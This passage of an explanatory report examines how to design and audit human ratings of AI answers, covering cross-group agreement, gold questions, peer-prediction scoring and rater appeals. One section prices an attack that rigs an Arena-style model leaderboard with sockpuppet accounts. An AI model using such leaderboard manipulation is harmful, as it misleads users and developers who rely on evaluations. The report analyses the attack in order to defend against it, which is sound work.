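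Raters can also block a good note by marking it down. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a minority of raters doing this to helpful notes and concluded that the system is vulnerable. Requiring support from both sides makes blocking easier, because one side's opposition can be enough.

### Does this suit judgments of AI answers?

Cross-group agreement suits questions that divide people along familiar lines, such as whether an answer about immigration is fair. It would greatly reduce the influence of an activist who marks down every answer that favors the other side.

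However, the system needs many ratings of the same item, from people who have also rated many other items. Most AI answers have only one reader. A ranking of models comes closer because thousands of people vote on each model, but many of them vote too rarely for the system to infer their viewpoint.

Requiring agreement between groups also discards preferences that a developer may want to know about. If one group likes brief answers and another likes detailed ones, neither style will get support from both, although the best solution may be to give each group what it likes. Agreement also doesn't help when the groups share a weakness. People on the left and right may both enjoy flattery, and two programmers who otherwise disagree can miss the same security hole.

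X uses only one scale of viewpoints, and the main division among people who judge AI answers may not be political. Adding more scales could capture other divisions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system might then look for agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humor or a certain tone.

### What an attack would cost

Suppose someone wants to move a model from second to first place on a ranking like Arena's. The move takes 45,000 comparisons. Huang and colleagues estimate that learning to recognize the model costs $440. For Community Notes, Selvam and colleagues price an account at $3 a month and the time a person spends on a rating at $0.05. This example uses the price of a rating for each comparison.

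| Voting rule | What the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open voting | 45,000 comparisons | $2,690 |
| Limit of 50 comparisons per account per month | 900 accounts for a month | $5,390 |
| Same limit, and votes count only after a month of reliable voting | 900 accounts for two months | $10,340 |
| Same limit, and both groups of voters must favor the model | 900 accounts for two months, split between the groups | $10,340 |

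The last two rules take an attacker the same effort to beat because both require accounts with a voting history. Cross-group agreement is more useful against real supporters of one company, who may all belong to the same group and can't easily supply votes from the other.

All these costs are small for a company that expects a higher rank to bring in customers. They depend heavily on how many comparisons the attacker needs. If 700 are enough, as Min and colleagues' results suggest for some models, the attacker needs only 14 accounts, and the attack costs $154 under either of the last two rules, plus the cost of learning to recognize the models. Checking the result against the votes of a random 1% of accounts, much as X does with notes, would raise the $154 to about $15,400.

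## Testing a design before relying on it

Before hiring raters, a designer can write short programs that imitate lazy ones and score them with the real payment rule to see how much they would earn. The program that played Google's labeling game without looking at the pictures was a test of this kind, but it came after the game had launched.

The trial needs a few hundred pairs of drafts with trusted verdicts, judgments of the same pairs by raters the designer has watched work carefully, and a record of how long those raters took. The designer replaces one careful rater with each of several programs in turn, which flip a coin, always pick the left draft, pick the longer draft, or copy a chatbot, and calculates what each program would have earned. With a peer score, the designer should also replace half the raters and then nearly all of them, because a shortcut earns more when more raters use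 the same one.

Suppose annotators earn $10 whenever a checked choice is right, and the designer checks 25% of choices, a little more than the 20% needed to deter coin flipping. On ordinary pairs, careful annotators are right 80% of the time, a chatbot is right 75% of the time, and the longer draft is better 65% of the time. The table compares random checks with gold questions that make up 25% of the work, chosen so that picking the longer draft and copying the chatbot each give the right answer on only half of them.

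| Strategy | Effort cost | Reward, random checks | After cost | Reward, balanced gold | After cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares carefully | $0.60 | $2.00 | $1.40 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| Flips a coin | $0 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Always picks the left draft | $0 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Picks the longer draft | $0 | $1.63 | $1.63 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Copies a chatbot | $0.08 | $1.88 | $1.80 | $1.25 | $1.17 |

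A design passes only if every lazy strategy earns less than careful work after subtracting the value of the rater's effort. Random checks fail this test because copying a chatbot pays $0.40 more per pair than reading. The balanced gold questions pass if careful annotators answer more than 74% of them correctly. That accuracy needs to be measured, since people may also get wrong the questions that a chatbot gets wrong. The designer should also balance combinations of cues, so that a rule such as "pick the longer draft unless the chatbot objects" does no better than chance.

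Paying annotators $5 per point of peer score makes shortcuts more profitable than honest work, even when everyone else is careful. An honest annotator nets $0.30 per pair, compared with $0.45 for one who picks the longer draft and $0.67 for one who copies the chatbot.

Even a simple test, such as running a program that always gives the same answer, catches real mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a peer-grading scheme from an exercise in AI-assisted economic theory. An internal review rejected the scheme because a grader's score did not depend on the grader's own judgment, so giving everything the same grade earned a score at least as high as honest grading.

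Picking the longer answer works much better as a shortcut in some collections than in others. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the medical answers people preferred were systematically longer, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect of length in another dataset. A shortcut is also harder to beat when careful raters often miss the intended answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practicing lawyers picked the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. If the longer document were the one meant to be better 70% of the time, lawyers paid for matching the intended answers would earn more by always picking the longer document than by reading both.

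### Pay per minute

Raters' saved time is worth more than $18 an hour if they can spend it judging more pairs. If a click takes six seconds, a careful annotator under the balanced design earns $1.00 a minute, while one who picks at random earns $12.50. The simplest remedy is to limit how many pairs each person can judge, so that clicking faster doesn't earn more.

A design can also reduce the pay for guessing. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a bonus that a rater receives in full only by answering every gold question correctly. A wrong answer forfeits the bonus, while skipping a doubtful question only reduces it. For two-way choices, each added gold question halves the expected bonus of a rater who guesses at random. With seven questions, a random guesser wins 0.8% of the time and a careful annotator who skips nothing wins 21% of the time, just enough for careful work to pay better per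 minute. But careful annotators then lose the bonus on four batches out of five, and many would quit.

### How many checks it takes to judge one person

Suppose a company wants to distinguish annotators who are right 80% of the time from those who pick the longer draft and are right 65% of the time. It sets the cutoff halfway, at 72.5%, so an annotator needs at least 37 correct answers out of 50, or 73 out of 100, to pass.

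| Checked items | Careful annotators who fail | Length followers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |

Even at these rates, a test of a mostly honest workforce can fail more careful annotators than length followers. If 180 of 200 annotators are careful and 20 follow length, a 50-item test fails about 20 careful people and 18 length followers. A 100-item test fails about 6 careful people and 19 length followers.

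Improving the gold questions helps more than adding more of them. If the longer answer is correct on only half the gold questions, the company can lower the cutoff to 65%, and a 50-question test then misjudges fewer than 1% of careful annotators and 2% of those who simply pick the longer answer. Harder questions also help. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers differed clearly on hard tasks and hardly at all on easy ones, so a test full of easy questions mostly shows who is paying attention.

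Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 500 pairs, that is about 22 questions, and 30% of length followers would pass the 72.5% cutoff. The rule is a poor basis for dismissing individual workers because it comes from work on combining many people's estimates, where an error about one person does little harm.

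### Whether scores rank raters correctly

In a truthful equilibrium, honest work pays a rater best on average, but a company can't conclude from this that the rater with the higher score did the better work. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) uses the term *measurement integrity* for how reliably a rule's payments measure the quality of each person's reports. The paper points out that giving a student an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as giving the student a B, even though the average grade is about the same.

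One study simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' work on every assignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The graders varied in effort and harshness, but all reported honestly. The best ranking of graders came from measuring the distance between the grade a student gave and the average of the four grades that work received, a score with no theoretical protection against lying. With enough assignments, it correlated almost perfectly with the graders' true accuracy.

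Most peer-prediction rules did worse than that, and worse than plain output agreement. The exceptions were two rules that first used a statistical model to estimate each grader's harshness and reliability. Kong's rule, which has some of the strongest theoretical guarantees, would have given every student zero if the researchers had not changed the setup. Grades from four semesters of a university algorithms course were much noisier, but the same five methods performed best.

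Burrell and Schoenebeck measured how many places one student could gain by gaming the score. Under the simple score, a student gained places by moving every grade toward the usual one, no matter how many others did the same. When most of the class gave 10 to everything, a student who joined in gained places under all the leading methods except one of the two model-based rules. That rule almost never rewarded any strategy they tried, and it still ranked students fairly well. But they left out low-effort cues such as typos, so it is unknown whether the rule would resist a shared habit of judging by length.

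Xu and colleagues built on this work with a test that needs no trusted verdicts. The designer takes a random rater's real answers, replaces some with random ones, and compares the drop in score with the normal spread of scores. For example, a careful annotator matches a careful partner on 68% of 100 pairs, give or take 4.7 points. Replacing 20 answers with coin flips lowers the match rate by 3.6 points. If the designer instead checked all 100 answers against trusted verdicts, the same replacement would lower the score by 6 points, with a normal spread of 4. Matching one partner is therefore about as informative as checking 26 answers. Chen and colleagues scrambled people's sushi rankings a little at a time, and average pay under their rule fell steadily as the scrambling increased.

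Coin flips are the easiest shortcut for the design to catch. If the annotator instead chooses by length on those 20 pairs, the match rate falls by only 1.8 points, or rises by about 8 points if the partner always chooses by length. The designer should therefore repeat the test with every shortcut from the trial run.

### Signs that a working design is failing

Raters learn, so a design that passed in March can fail by June.

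| Change in live data | What it may mean | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become less varied | Raters have settled on a default answer | Compare with new raters on the same items |
| Agreement rises but accuracy on checks does not | Raters share a shortcut | See whether length or a chatbot predicts their answers |
| Responses get faster | Skimming, or practice | Check accuracy on hard items |
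| Old gold questions go better than new ones | The answers have leaked | Track each question's results from its first week |
| Several raters make the same mistakes | Copying, or a shared chatbot | Compare with mistakes other raters and chatbots make |

Rising agreement is the most useful of these signs because it can be compared with a benchmark. Careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes match on 68% of pairs. If matches climb to 75% while accuracy stays at 80%, the annotators are increasingly making the same mistakes. Agreement is also higher when some pairs are harder for everyone, so the change over time is more informative than the level.

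The same arithmetic applies to clusters of errors. Two careful annotators who judge the same 50 pairs make about ten mistakes each and share about two by chance, so eight shared mistakes need an explanation. AI raters need a different benchmark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

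Other signs mislead more easily. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) simulates one type of spammer as someone who gives the same answer at least ten times in a row. But an honest annotator who judges 500 pairs in random order has a 38% chance of picking the same side ten times in a row at some point. A spammer can also give varied answers by guessing in the usual proportions. *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017) mixed simulated spammers of this kind into real data, and its method gave more than half of them very low reliability scores and none a high one.

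Speed is a weak sign of a rater's accuracy. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer labeling videos missed slightly less (a correlation of 0.23), but the labels they gave were barely more likely to be correct (0.04). A sudden change in a rater's pace is a better reason to check their work than a naturally quick pace.

### When the suspect is honest

A rater who is falsely accused of spamming can lose a week's pay or an account they rely on for income. The company also loses good raters. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) notes that honest workers are less willing to come back after a system mistakes them for spammers.

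A warning sign should trigger a review, not a penalty. *VQA Therapy* (2023) used 20 crowd workers to mark parts of images. Whenever a worker gave certain answers more than 1.25 times as often as average, it inspected at least ten of that worker's recent tasks by hand. It also reviewed everyone's work at the start and sent feedback. Only 12 workers passed the first review without any issues, but 18 passed the second and all 20 passed the third. Dismissing workers after one failure would have removed eight people who only needed an explanation.

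A second test on fresh questions helps protect careful annotators from false accusations. If the company with 200 annotators retests only those who fail the first 50 items, about 2 careful annotators fail both tests, along with 16 of the 20 length followers. This produces fewer false accusations than a single 100-item test, and most annotators take only the first test.

The answer key can also be wrong. If 5% of gold answers are mistaken, a careful annotator scores 77% on average instead of 80%, and the share of such annotators who fail a 50-item test rises from 11% to 25%. Retesting doesn't solve this if the new answer key has similar mistakes, but letting annotators appeal can. In *SemStyle* (2018), workers had to get 70% of gold questions right but could challenge an answer, and some challenges succeeded. The researchers revised or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong.

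In a fair appeal, the rater sees the disputed items and can give reasons, and a reviewer who doesn't know the original verdict decides. If the rater wins, the company should correct the question and rescore everyone who answered it. Raters should keep their pay for finished work during the appeal. The company must also remove disputed questions from the hidden set, since the appeal reveals them.

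### Three ways to combine the parts

When the outcome can easily be checked later, the feedback should rely mainly on that outcome. For two bug fixes, the system can record which draft the programmer chooses and test both. If each draft passes 60% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one passes in 48% of cases, and that draft is counted as better. Both pass in 36% of cases, and the programmer's choice decides between them. Both fail in the remaining 16%, which provide little evidence about preference. This design needs no bonuses or peer scores, but an expert should review a random sample for faults that tests miss, such as security holes.

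If only experts can judge the outcome, the balanced gold questions from the trial are a good starting point. Suppose 200 annotators each judge 200 pairs, 50 of them gold, and earn $10 for each correct gold answer. Afterward, an expert checks ten ordinary pairs per annotator, at $10 per pair, to see whether annotators have learned to spot the gold questions. The company pays about $80,000 in bonuses and $20,000 for expert checks, and gets 30,000 new judgments at $3.33 each. It can use peer scores to help decide whose work to review, but should not base pay on them.

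A majority vote of three careful annotators is right 89.6% of the time and costs $10 at these prices, the same as one expert verdict. If the experts are more accurate than that and have time, the company should ask them instead. The elaborate design makes sense only when experts are scarce or annotators cost less than in this example.

Pure preferences, such as which of two poems someone likes, have no correct answer, and paying for agreement would penalize raters with minority tastes. The best raters are people who want a poem and will use the one they choose. Paid raters should get a fixed rate for a limited number of pairs and be allowed to say they have no preference. The designer can repeat some pairs with the positions swapped and the lengths changed, and include a few pairs in which one answer plainly ignores the request. Failing those few is a reason to review a rater's work, but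 disagreeing with other raters is not. A rater can still ask a chatbot which poem to choose, so the designer should compare raters' choices with those of several chatbots and ask the raters who match most closely to discuss a few new pairs live.
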